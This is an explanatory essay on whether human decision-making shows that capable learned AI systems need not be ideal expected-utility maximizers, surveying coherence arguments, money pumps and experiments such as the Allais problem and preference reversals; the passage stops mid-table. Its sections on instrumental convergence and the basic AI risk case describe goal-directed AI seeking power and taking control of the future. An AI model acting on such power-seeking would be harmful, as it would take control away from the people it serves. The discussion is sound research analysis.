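# Humans as evidence about whether capable learned agents resemble ideal maximizers

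## What is an ideal maximizer, and what are humans said to show?

An ideal maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility under one fixed utility function over outcomes. A recurring question in the theory of AI risk is whether agents that become very capable also come to resemble ideal maximizers. A learned agent is one whose behaviour comes mostly from a learning process and not from a designer's written instructions, such as a person or an AI system trained on data. People are the most capable learned agents outside artificial intelligence, so they are an obvious source of evidence on this question.

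Some writers argue that people are highly capable without being consistent maximizers, so a capable AI need not be one either. Others reply that people still pursue power, resources and long-term plans, so an AI need not be an ideal maximizer to be dangerous. Judging either argument requires a fairly precise definition of a maximizer. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, provides one.

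### Expected utility and its axioms

The utility of an outcome is a number for how strongly an agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every outcome o that the action a might bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a good small example. A walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5 to her, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with her hands free is worth 10. If she takes the umbrella she gets 5 whatever the weather. If she leaves it, she gets 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So she takes it.

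Suppose her ranking of the three outcomes stays the same, but their values change to 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free. Taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. What she ought to do therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, as well as on their order.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory in 1944, measured those distances with gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds change until she does not mind which she gets. If she reaches that point when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, then Bangkok is 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and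 Cardiff is 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer.

Their theorem rests on four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences:

- Completeness. She can compare any two options: she finds one at least as good as the other, or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity. If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity. If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. It follows that no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. This sounds wrong when the bad outcome is death, until one remembers that people cross the road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.
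- Independence. If she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing. What two gambles have in common should not affect her choice between them.

A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. In the AI literature, coherence means having preferences that satisfy axioms like these. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires all four. Completeness is doubtful for options as different as two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, and people regularly violate independence in experiments.

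The theorem shows only that a coherent person can be described as maximizing expected utility. Several philosophers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, object that she may not have the probabilities and utilities in that description, since other descriptions also fit her choices, including some in which she is not maximizing at all.

### The money pump

The usual argument against having incoherent preferences is that they cost money. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar to swap any of these for one she likes better. She starts with A. A trader sells her a swap from A to C, then from C to B, then from B to A. She now has A again and is 3 dollars poorer. Ten rounds of this cost her 30 dollars. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a similar example in which a dean in 1955 sells an academic three job contracts in a circle at 20 dollars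 a swap. The academic ends with his original offer and 60 dollars less.

One objection is that the pump fails if she knows all three offers in advance. She can predict that she will take the third, so accepting the second would leave her with A and 3 dollars poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C and only 1 dollar poorer. She prefers C to A, so she refuses the second offer, having paid a dollar for something she likes better.

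Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. The trader first asks for a dollar to end the bargaining and leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that, to swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take C over A at the last offer. At the middle offer she is therefore really choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer she is really choosing between A less a dollar and B, so she pays, as long as her preference for A over B is worth more than a dollar to her. Her foresight leads her to pay, even though she could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson finds arguments of this type for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity.

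People usually conclude that an agent that avoids all such predictable losses must be maximizing expected utility, according to *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Whether the prospect of loss pushes agents toward consistency is a separate, empirical question.

### Why any behaviour maximizes something

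The money pump argument can be extended to machines. On this view, a system much cleverer than its makers would fix any inconsistency they could notice, so it would look to them like an expected-utility maximizer, and maximizers are dangerous. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) accepted that such a system would look like a maximizer but denied that it would therefore be dangerous.

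He objects that any agent can be described as maximizing some utility function. Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, meaning the action it would take after any possible history of the world. Define U(h, a) as 1 if a is the action that the policy picks after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the agent maximizes U perfectly, whatever it does. A robot that only twitches is a maximizer by this standard, and so is an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A. No trader can exploit the twitching robot either, since it is hard to say that it has preferences to exploit.

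The same trick works for the woman in the money pump. If paying three dollars and holding A again has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0, she got exactly what she wanted. Such preferences can make sense. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not pumped him for money, because he wanted to visit Paris and come back. Gustafsson addresses the same difficulty, which is that if the theorist may divide outcomes as finely as he likes, so that "A" and "A when I could have kept A for free" count as different outcomes, then no series of choices is ever irrational. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when reason requires indifference between them.

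Even if Shah is right, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do constrain someone who already has preferences and chooses among gambles. They constrain almost nothing when an "outcome" is an entire history of the universe and the observer sees only which history came about. Shah did not deny that some maximizers are worrying. He argued that an explicit utility function inside an agent must be fairly simple, and that an agent maximizing a simple function will probably behave as though it had goals. In a later comment on Grace's post, he added that the coherence argument works if one starts by assuming that the agent cares about things and that those things are simple. He rejects the step from "intelligent" to "cares about something", which he thinks no theorem establishes.

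All this applies to people as much as to robots. The claim that people are not maximizers is false if any utility function is allowed, since Shah's function fits everyone. It is informative only if the function must be over outcomes, stable and fairly simple. Grace gives the example of a creature that will trade fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays, but ten on any other day. The creature is coherent because it cares whether it is Tuesday. An observer can make nearly any erratic shopper coherent in the same way, by adding enough such conditions to her tastes. At some point the function is only a list of what she did, and can't be used to predict what she will do next.

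Even with that restriction, it is not obvious what it would mean for a real agent to be a maximizer. Grace replies to Shah that coherence depends on what happens inside the agent. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is happy sitting there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only one contains a conflict. On this view, preferences are real and lie behind behaviour, and whether an agent is coherent depends on how its preferences fit together.

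Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied under Grace's post that nobody has said what those inner preferences are, and that when Grace tries to define them she falls back on behaviour. He compares expected utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies at zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take enough damage, but that does not mean people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a theory of health points which told doctors how to ration care would be a great advance. Ngo agreed, but said he still would not want anyone to design an artificial liver by asking how to give it the most health points.

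Ngo seems right that the concept of a maximizer is loose when applied to people in everyday life, who care about things as different as their careers and their children. The concept is more precise in a laboratory, where the experimenter fixes the outcomes as sums of money and states the odds. Researchers can then test whether a subject is a maximizer, and the subject fails if no reasonably simple function of the money fits their choices.

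### From thermostat to near-maximizer

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses a spectrum to describe agents that have something like goals but fall short of the ideal. The spectrum starts with a thermostat. Next comes a thermostat with a better algorithm for adjusting the heat, then one that also controls the windows. Far along the spectrum is a system that takes every cost-effective opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, which might include rebuilding the house, paying for research, influencing the surrounding culture and running a mining empire.

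Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything on this spectrum that pushes toward goals without being a utility maximizer. Exact maximization is computationally intractable, so the term covers every physical thing with goals: "We are all pseudo-agents, at best". She places weak pseudo-agents below people on the spectrum. They raise the chance of some result without looking for new ways to reach it. Her example is a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", that together tidy a house quite reliably. There is no reason to expect the machine to cope in an unfamiliar house, or to become more of a maximizer unless some of its reflexes happen to make it work on itself. Grace doubts that a single spectrum captures all this, since the tendency to make oneself more consistent may be different from being consistent.

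The far end of the spectrum worries people because of instrumental convergence, the claim that power, resources and survival are useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents with any of those goals are likely to seek them. An agent that wants the world a certain way has reason to control anything that helps it change the world. Grace illustrates the resulting conflict with one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could be satisfied, since everything could be a red cube. But if either project might fail for lack of energy, they are rivals for it.

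Instrumental convergence presupposes goals. Shah makes this point about Stephen Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, a classic statement of the claim, which begins by defining an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish. The claim is also weaker for goals that expire soon. For example, someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the game raising money for better chess training.

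### The two inferences from people

Grace reconstructs the usual case for catastrophic risk from AI in three steps. Superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. If they are, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Such systems would be able to take control of the future, so the future will very likely be bad. Grace then points out that "goal-directed" may change meaning between these steps. The step about bad outcomes works if the term means utility-maximizing, because a maximizer of almost any goal has reason to take everything. But the forces expected to make AI goal-directed, such as commercial demand for systems that carry out whole tasks, might produce only pseudo-agents rather than utility maximizers.

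Inference A uses people to argue that they might:

1. People are highly capable learned agents.
2. People are not ideal maximizers: no stable and fairly simple utility function over outcomes fits their choices.
3. Capable AI systems that come out of a learning process will be like people in this respect.
4. So capability does not bring maximization with it, and a capable AI need not be an ideal maximizer.

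Inference B starts from the same fact and goes elsewhere:

1. People are not ideal maximizers.
2. People nevertheless gain power and resources and carry out long plans, sometimes at great cost to others.
3. An AI system could do the same while being no closer to a maximizer than people are.
4. So danger does not need maximization.

The two conclusions do not conflict. Inference A is evidence against the claim that superhuman AI will be goal-directed, if that means maximizing. Inference B is evidence against the assumption that only a maximizer's goals are deadly, on which the step from goal-directed AI to terrible outcomes seemed to rest. A person who accepts both thinks that one argument for the alarming conclusion fails but that another may succeed. Grace's essay contains support for both inferences. Her pseudo-agents support inference A, and she imagines a future in which AI systems try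 to make Walmart profitable much as an employee would, with plans and forecasts but no designs on anyone's brain. She also makes a brief version of inference B when she writes that human beings, though perhaps not far along her spectrum, seem "enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming".

The pseudonymous blogger DragonGod (2023) argues for inference A in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*. A system is strongly coherent if its decisions are well described as picking whatever action maximizes the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod holds that no human or other animal works this way and that deep learning is unlikely to produce anything that does. DragonGod's evidence includes the observation that mammals seem to value play, friendship and love for their own sake, although these presumably spread because they helped animals survive and breed.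 On this view, animals have many values, each active in its own circumstances, rather than one final goal with everything else as a means. DragonGod labels all this low-confidence speculation, and the claim about humans is better supported than the claim about deep learning.

Inference A depends mainly on its third premise. If the measurements support premise 2, people are a counterexample to the claim that capability always brings maximization, but one counterexample does not show that AI will probably go the same way. Commenters under the post also objected that agents that are not maximizers could still build one, and that people are already building new kinds of mind. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated intelligence; engineers can only find one through a search process such as training, and search does not yield maximizers. The reply was that engineers can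 always wrap a trained mind in a loop that generates plans, scores them against a fixed goal and carries out the best one. Such a system would be clumsy at first but could improve. This reply seems fair, because premise 3 concerns what learning produces when left alone, and engineers can intervene.

Inference B also shows only that falling short of the ideal doesn't guarantee safety, not how far short an agent would have to fall to be safe. Grace makes the same complaint about the case for danger. Some amount of goal-directedness between a rock's and a perfect maximizer's must be enough for disaster, but nobody has worked out how much. The premise that both inferences share has a similar problem. If no physical system can maximize exactly, then people are not ideal maximizers, but for the same reason neither is a ruinously powerful machine, so the premise offers no reassurance. To be useful,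 it must specify how far from the ideal people are, and in which kinds of choice.

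## How far do people's choices depart from expected-utility maximization?

Experimenters have measured departures from expected-utility maximization in two ways. Some look for pairs of choices that no utility function over the payoffs could produce, and count the people who make them. Others give each person many choices and measure how closely a single utility function fits them all. People do badly on the first kind of test and fairly well on the second, and most of the disagreement about human rationality is about how to interpret the two results together.

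### The Allais problem

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test of the independence axiom in 1953. Kahneman and Tversky gave a version of it to students and university staff in *Prospect Theory* (1979). The sums were in Israeli pounds, and the median family then took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

Problem 1 offers a choice between:

- A: 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66, and nothing with probability 0.01
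- B: 2,400 for certain

Problem 2 offers a choice between:

- C: 2,500 with probability 0.33, otherwise nothing
- D: 2,400 with probability 0.34, otherwise nothing

Of 72 respondents, 82% chose B in Problem 1 and 83% chose C in Problem 2. To see the contradiction, let u be any utility function for money, with its zero set at u(0) = 0. Someone who prefers B to A must have

u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400)

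and taking 0.66 u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500).

Someone who prefers C to D must have

0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400).

No utility function fits both choices. Caution does not explain the pattern, since a cautious maximizer would take B and D and a bold one would take A and C. Problem 2 is Problem 1 with a 0.66 chance of 2,400 removed from each option, so if independence holds, the preference should be the same in both problems.

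Kahneman and Tversky report that 61% of respondents made the majority choice in both problems. That figure is a little odd, because the overlap must have been at least 65% if the same 72 people answered both, but either way most people chose inconsistently. Kahneman and Tversky attribute the pattern to a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to outcomes they are sure to get. People also choose inconsistently when no outcome is certain. In another pair of problems, 86% preferred a 0.90 chance of 3,000 to a 0.45 chance of 6,000, but 73% preferred a 0.001 chance of 6,000 to a 0.002 chance of 3,000. The smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one in both problems, so an expected-utility maximizer would choose the same way in both.

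The typical respondent's choices could still fit expected-utility maximization if winning nothing feels worse when she has turned down a sure 2,400, as it probably does. But then her utility depends on the other options as well as on the money, and adding conditions of this kind lets a utility function fit any choices.

The 1979 experiments used hypothetical choices made by small groups. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the original 20 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums adjusted to local incomes. The choices were again hypothetical, though they cite several studies in which real money made little difference. They compared 13 pairs of problems, and the effect in the Allais pair went in the same direction as in 1979 in every country. Overall, 77% of the effects were smaller than the originals.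 Across all the pairs, expected-utility theory could account for about 44% of the responses. Another 47% fitted only prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, which weights probabilities unevenly and measures gains and losses relative to a person's current position. The remaining 9% fitted neither.

The 47% somewhat overstates how inconsistent people are. Several of the pairs compare gambles over gains with the same gambles over losses, and a person who avoids risk with gains but takes it with losses violates expected-utility theory only if her utility must depend on her total wealth. If it can depend on changes in wealth, a utility curve with a kink or bend at zero describes her choices. But this can't explain one of the pairs. In one problem, the respondent receives 1,000 and then chooses between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. In the other, she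 receives 2,000 and chooses between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both problems offer 1,500 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, yet people in all 19 countries shifted toward the gamble when it was described as a loss.

A trader could profit from people's answers to another pair of questions. In 1979, 65% of respondents chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. They also considered a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. They had to choose before the game began, so the final odds were the same as in the first question. But the two-stage description moves people toward the 3,000, since they tend to ignore the first stage, which both options share. Suppose such a person holds a ticket for a 25% chance of 3,000. She pays the trader a pound to exchange it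 for a 20% chance of 4,000. The trader then describes the same two tickets as a two-stage game, and she pays a pound to change back. The trader can do this only as long as she does not notice that both descriptions are of the same tickets.

### Prices that contradict choices

A person's choices can also contradict the prices she puts on things. If she would rather have one bet than another, she should ask more money for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets to break this rule. A typical pair was:

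- the safer bet: a 0.99 chance to win 4 dollars and a 0.01 chance to lose 1 dollar
- the long shot: a 0.33 chance to win 16 dollars and a 0.67 chance to lose 2 dollars

"Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions" (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) describes an experiment in which 173 male undergraduates chose which bet they would rather play from each of several pairs. Each pair contained a safer bet and a long shot with nearly the same average payoff, such as $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students went through the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Whenever 127 of these students had chosen the safer bet, they later put a higher price on the long shot. The students said they held the choices they reversed just as strongly as the others, so they were not simply indifferent.

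Two more experiments tested whether this depended on selling or on imaginary money. In the second, students named the highest price they would pay for a bet instead of the lowest they would sell it for. In the third, 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel for real winnings. They made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before their final one. The table gives the share of choices that the later prices contradicted, calculated from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

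| Experiment | People | Price named | Money | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | selling | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | buying | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | selling | real | 56% | 11% |

If people were merely careless, the two right-hand columns would be about equal, but in every experiment people reversed mainly in one direction. The columns are closest in the second experiment, where people offered less for the long shots and small variations in price could more easily change which bet was priced higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downward, usually not far enough, while someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment supports this, because the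 prices people named were related to the size of the prizes and not to the size of the possible losses, whereas their choices were related to the possible losses and not at all to the prizes.

Economists suspected that preference reversals were a laboratory artefact. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to show that the effect had no bearing on economics. They designed experiments to rule out explanations such as weak incentives or indifference between the bets. The reversals persisted, and paying people according to their decisions seemed to make them more common, though later modelling has cast doubt on the measure used for that comparison. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, who might be expected to know how much a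 bet is worth.

Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to the way the experimenter asks the question, combined with some randomness in choice. They also note that Cox and Grether (1996) made reversals rarer. If the method of asking is responsible, reversals are a more serious problem for expected-utility theory than the Allais problem is. The Allais respondent may have stable preferences that violate the theory, whereas the student who reverses seems to have had no definite preference until asked, and then to have formed one in a way that depended on the question.

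A trader could also exploit this reversal if he found a person whose buying and selling prices agreed. Say she values the long shot at 6 dollars and the safer bet at 4, but prefers the safer bet when choosing between them. She buys the long shot from him for 6 dollars, swaps it for the safer bet, and sells that back to him for 4, so she has lost 2 dollars and has no bet. But people in the buying experiment offered much less for the long shots than people in the selling experiment had demanded, which protects them from much of this loss.

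### Do people prefer in circles?

The simplest money pump requires a person with cyclic preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky looked for such people using five gambles, each shown on a card with its prize and a disc whose black sector showed the chance of winning.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
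| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Neighbouring discs look almost alike, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference in chance and take the larger prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The difference in chance between a and e is obvious, and he expected the same people to prefer e to a. He tested 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each of them made every comparison 20 times over five weekly sessions. People do not always answer the same question the same way, so Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. By that standard he could reject transitivity statistically for five of the eight. The first of these five chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%,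 but a over e only 15%.

Another of the eight subjects afterwards described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had predicted it. When asked whether it might lead to circular choices, the subject said he didn't think so but wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to his subjects, they said they were almost certain their own preferences were transitive.

Forty years later, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that the evidence does not show circular preferences. In their example, a doctoral student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Her choices follow this pattern because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place.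 Her order is centre, library, shop on Monday, library, shop, centre on Wednesday, and shop, centre, library on Friday. Each order is transitive, and the circular pattern appears only when the three days are combined.

So they test something else. Suppose that a person always chooses according to some transitive ranking, but that the ranking may differ from one moment to the next. Write P(x,y) for the probability that she chooses x over y. Then for any three options

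P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

Whenever she ranks x above y and y above z, she must also rank x above z, so she cannot hold the first two rankings together more often than she holds the third. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must therefore choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The adviser passes because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1, the maximum allowed.

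Tversky's first subject fails slightly on her raw frequencies. Her figures for a, c and e are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.15, and 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 is 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. With only 20 choices for each pair, an excess this small could be chance, so one person's figures are weak evidence. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore went back to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They conclude that violations occur about as often as false alarms would, roughly 5% of the time, even though some of these experiments were designed to produce them.

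Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questions the test's assumption that a person draws a ranking at random each time she chooses. Overall choice frequencies can hide intransitive preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in half her sessions, and has the opposite preferences in the other half. She chooses each option in a pair half the time, so she satisfies the inequality, yet her preferences are never transitive. Evidence from replications of Tversky's experiment is also mixed. Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six of them in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* and found that many people violated his majority standard in a predictable way, but other researchers who repeated the experiment have found few people who follow the rule he described.

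Whoever is right about the statistics, circular preferences are rare enough that experimenters have to look for them deliberately. Tversky did not claim that people are generally intransitive. He selected his subjects, hid the exact probabilities and spaced the gambles carefully. When he widened the differences in probability in a later group of 36 students, the number who met his screening criterion fell from 13 to 6.

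Regenwetter and colleagues' model preserves transitivity by letting a person's ranking change from moment to moment, but an ideal maximizer has one fixed utility function. The adviser always aims to walk as little as possible and changes only her location, whereas in a laboratory the person is all that changes from one trial to the next. If that person's ranking of the same five gambles does shift, a trader who waits for each shift can charge for a swap every time, even though the ranking is transitive at every moment.

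### Scoring consistency

Another tradition in economics infers preferences from purchases. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the second basket would have cost less than she spent, she reveals that she strictly prefers the first, assuming she always wants more. Her purchases are inconsistent if these revealed preferences form a cycle that includes at least one strict preference. In the 1960s, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases contains no such cycle exactly when every purchase maximizes the same utility function within her budget, where that function rises as she gets more of each good.

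The consistency index, which economists call Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, turns this yes-or-no test into a score from 0 to 1. For example, in week 1 apples cost 2 dollars and pears 1 dollar, and a shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears for 10 dollars. In week 2 apples cost 1 dollar and pears 2 dollars, and she buys 2 apples and 5 pears for 12 dollars.

1. Price each basket in the other week. Her second basket would have cost 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 9 dollars in week 1, when she spent 10. Her first basket would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 dollars in week 2, when she spent 12.
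2. Look for a circle. In week 1 she could have had the second basket and a dollar left over, so she prefers the first. In week 2 she could have had the first basket and 4 dollars left over, so she prefers the second. No utility function fits both purchases.
3. Shrink the budgets. Multiply what she spent by a fraction e, and count a basket as affordable only if it costs no more than the reduced amount. The second basket stops being affordable in week 1 once 10e is less than 9, which is when e falls below 0.9. The circle is then broken.
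4. Her score is the largest fraction that breaks the circle, here 0.9 (strictly, any fraction just below it).

A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. A score of 0.9 means roughly that she behaves like someone who maximizes a utility function but wastes up to a tenth of her money. Her larger mistake in week 2 does not lower the score, because correcting the smaller one in week 1 is enough to remove the circularity in her choices.

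Choi, Kariv, Müller and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used the index on a broad sample of the Dutch population, 1,182 adults from an established household panel who took part online from home. In each of 25 decisions, participants divided money between two accounts by picking a point on a line on a screen. The computer then paid out one of the accounts, each with equal probability. The slope of the line set the price of money in one account in terms of money in the other. It changed from round to round, so the lines crossed often and people had many chances to make inconsistent choices. The average score was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the inconsistencies. Simulated participants who choose at random score much lower. Scores varied a good deal from person to person, partly in line with wealth and education.

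A score of 0.88 is closer to 1 than one might have guessed from the Allais problem, but the index tests a weaker condition than expected-utility maximization. It allows any utility function over pairs of payments, including functions that break independence, so it would not have detected the Allais respondents' violations. A participant could also score a perfect 1 without thinking about expected utility, by always putting equal sums in both accounts or always putting everything in the cheaper one.

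The same arithmetic gives the amount a trader could make from the shopper with the apples and pears. If he knew her habits, he could buy her second basket at week 1 prices for 9 dollars and sell it to her in week 2 for 12. He could also buy her first basket at week 2 prices for 8 dollars and sell it to her at week 1 prices for 10. He would earn 5 dollars on the 22 she spends, or 23%. This is more than twice the 10% implied by the consistency index, because he profits from both mistakes.

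In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) calculated how much money a trader could have extracted from households whose food purchases implied circular preferences. They used about two years of supermarket scanner records for 494 American households and found many such circles, but the typical amount was small, about 6% of what the household spent on the purchases involved. That is roughly an upper bound, since no trader could have known in advance what these households would buy, stored the food and sold it back to them. Some of the circles may also not be mistakes, because the scanner doesn't record changes in circumstances, such as a hot week in which a family buys more ice cream despite a higher price.

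### Odd preferences or hard sums?

These results raise the question of what people would choose if they could work out the problem without effort. Ryan Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) tries to answer this by comparing lotteries with what he calls mirrors. Both are described as a hundred boxes, each containing a sum of money. In a lottery, one box is opened at random and the participant receives what it contains. In a mirror, the participant receives the average of all the boxes for certain. If ten boxes contain $25 each and the rest are empty, the mirror pays exactly $2.50. Because a mirror involves no risk, people's attitudes to risk can't affect what it is worth to them.

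People misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries. They overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued those with many, which in a lottery looks like overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones. People who made these errors strongly with mirrors also tended to show the same pattern with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of what prospect theory treats as a preference is a mistake people make when a sum takes too much effort to calculate.

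Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and colleagues (2025) critiqued Oprea's study using his own data. About three quarters of his participants made at least one error on the questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. Most of the rest priced the mirrors close to their true value but still showed the familiar pattern with lotteries. They interpret this as evidence that many participants mistook the mirrors for lotteries and priced them accordingly.

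The critique considerably weakens Oprea's result but doesn't fully refute it. People who get every comprehension question right are probably also better at averaging a hundred boxes, so dropping everyone else removes the people who found the problem hard. However, difficulty explains some anomalies better than others. It fits the preference reversals, where people fix on the prize and adjust it badly, and Tversky's discs, which nobody could read exactly. It fits the Allais problem less well, because a person can choose consistently there without multiplying anything, just by noticing that both problems depend on the same one-point difference in the chance of winning.

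The cause of these departures matters for any comparison with machines. If people depart from maximization because arithmetic is tiring, an agent that calculates without effort should not show the same departures. If they depart because they care about certainty, or about how an outcome compares with what they might have had, greater ability would not remove the departures.

### How near people come

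The anomalies above involve small differences in average value. In the first Allais problem the gamble is worth 2,409 pounds on average and the sure sum 2,400, so even a person who cared only about averages would lose less than 0.4% by taking the sure sum. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets differed by a cent on average, and the best and worst of Tversky's gambles by 37 cents. Experimenters who want to catch people in a contradiction choose options that are nearly equally good, because a person whose preferences are slightly vague will contradict herself most easily there. Some losses are larger. In a simpler version of the Allais problem, 80% of respondents preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, which is worth 3,200 on average, but most of them preferred the gamble on 4,000 when both chances were divided by four. The two options differ in average value by about 6%, which is similar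 to the leakage in the grocery records.

When people buy ordinary goods at known prices, or divide money between two accounts in a single sitting, one utility function describes their choices to within about a tenth of their budget. Their choices depart further from expected-utility maximization, in directions psychologists can predict, when one option is certain, when the probabilities are very small, or when the same question is asked in a different form. It is unknown how close people come to maximizing in major life decisions. No one can list the prices and alternatives involved in choosing a career. People's preferences can also change as a reward gets closer, and a 25-round session at a computer cannot detect that inconsistency.

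The size of these departures affects both inferences from people to AI. Inference A depends on people being capable agents who are not maximizers, and the Allais results establish that in the strict sense. But an agent that wastes about a tenth of its budget is still a fairly good approximation to a maximizer, so it gives little reason to expect capable machines to be far from the ideal. Inference B is limited because people fall only modestly short of the ideal in the settings where the shortfall has been measured, so the human record cannot show that an agent much further from the ideal would be dangerous too.

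## Do ability, practice or correction make choices more consistent?

The average consistency score of ordinary adults does not show whether consistency rises or falls with ability. Inference A depends on consistency staying roughly the same as ability increases. If consistency does not rise with ability, a machine far more capable than any person might be no closer to an ideal maximizer than people are. If it does rise, a more capable agent should be closer. Economists have looked for such a rise by comparing people who differ in age, intelligence, schooling and trading experience. Other experimenters have shown people the contradictions in their choices to see whether they would correct them.

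### Age, intelligence and schooling

Young children are less capable than adults at most things, so comparing their choices is a natural way to test whether ability makes choices more consistent. In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry gave the same shopping problem to 31 second graders, 42 sixth graders and 55 economics undergraduates, who were about 7, 11 and 21 years old. Each person got 11 pages and circled the bundle they liked best on each. A page listed three to seven bundles of small bags of potato chips and boxes of fruit juice. The experimenters had already worked out which bundles a shopper could buy with a fixed sum at fixed prices, so participants didn't have to do the arithmetic. They had 30 seconds for each page and then went through the packet again to make changes. The experimenters then drew one page, offered a last chance to change the choice on it, and handed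 over the chosen bundle.

A choice counts as a violation if it forms a circle with any of the person's other choices, as the shopper's choices between apples and pears did.

| Group | People | Average violations (out of 11) | Share with none | Average consistency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 years old | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
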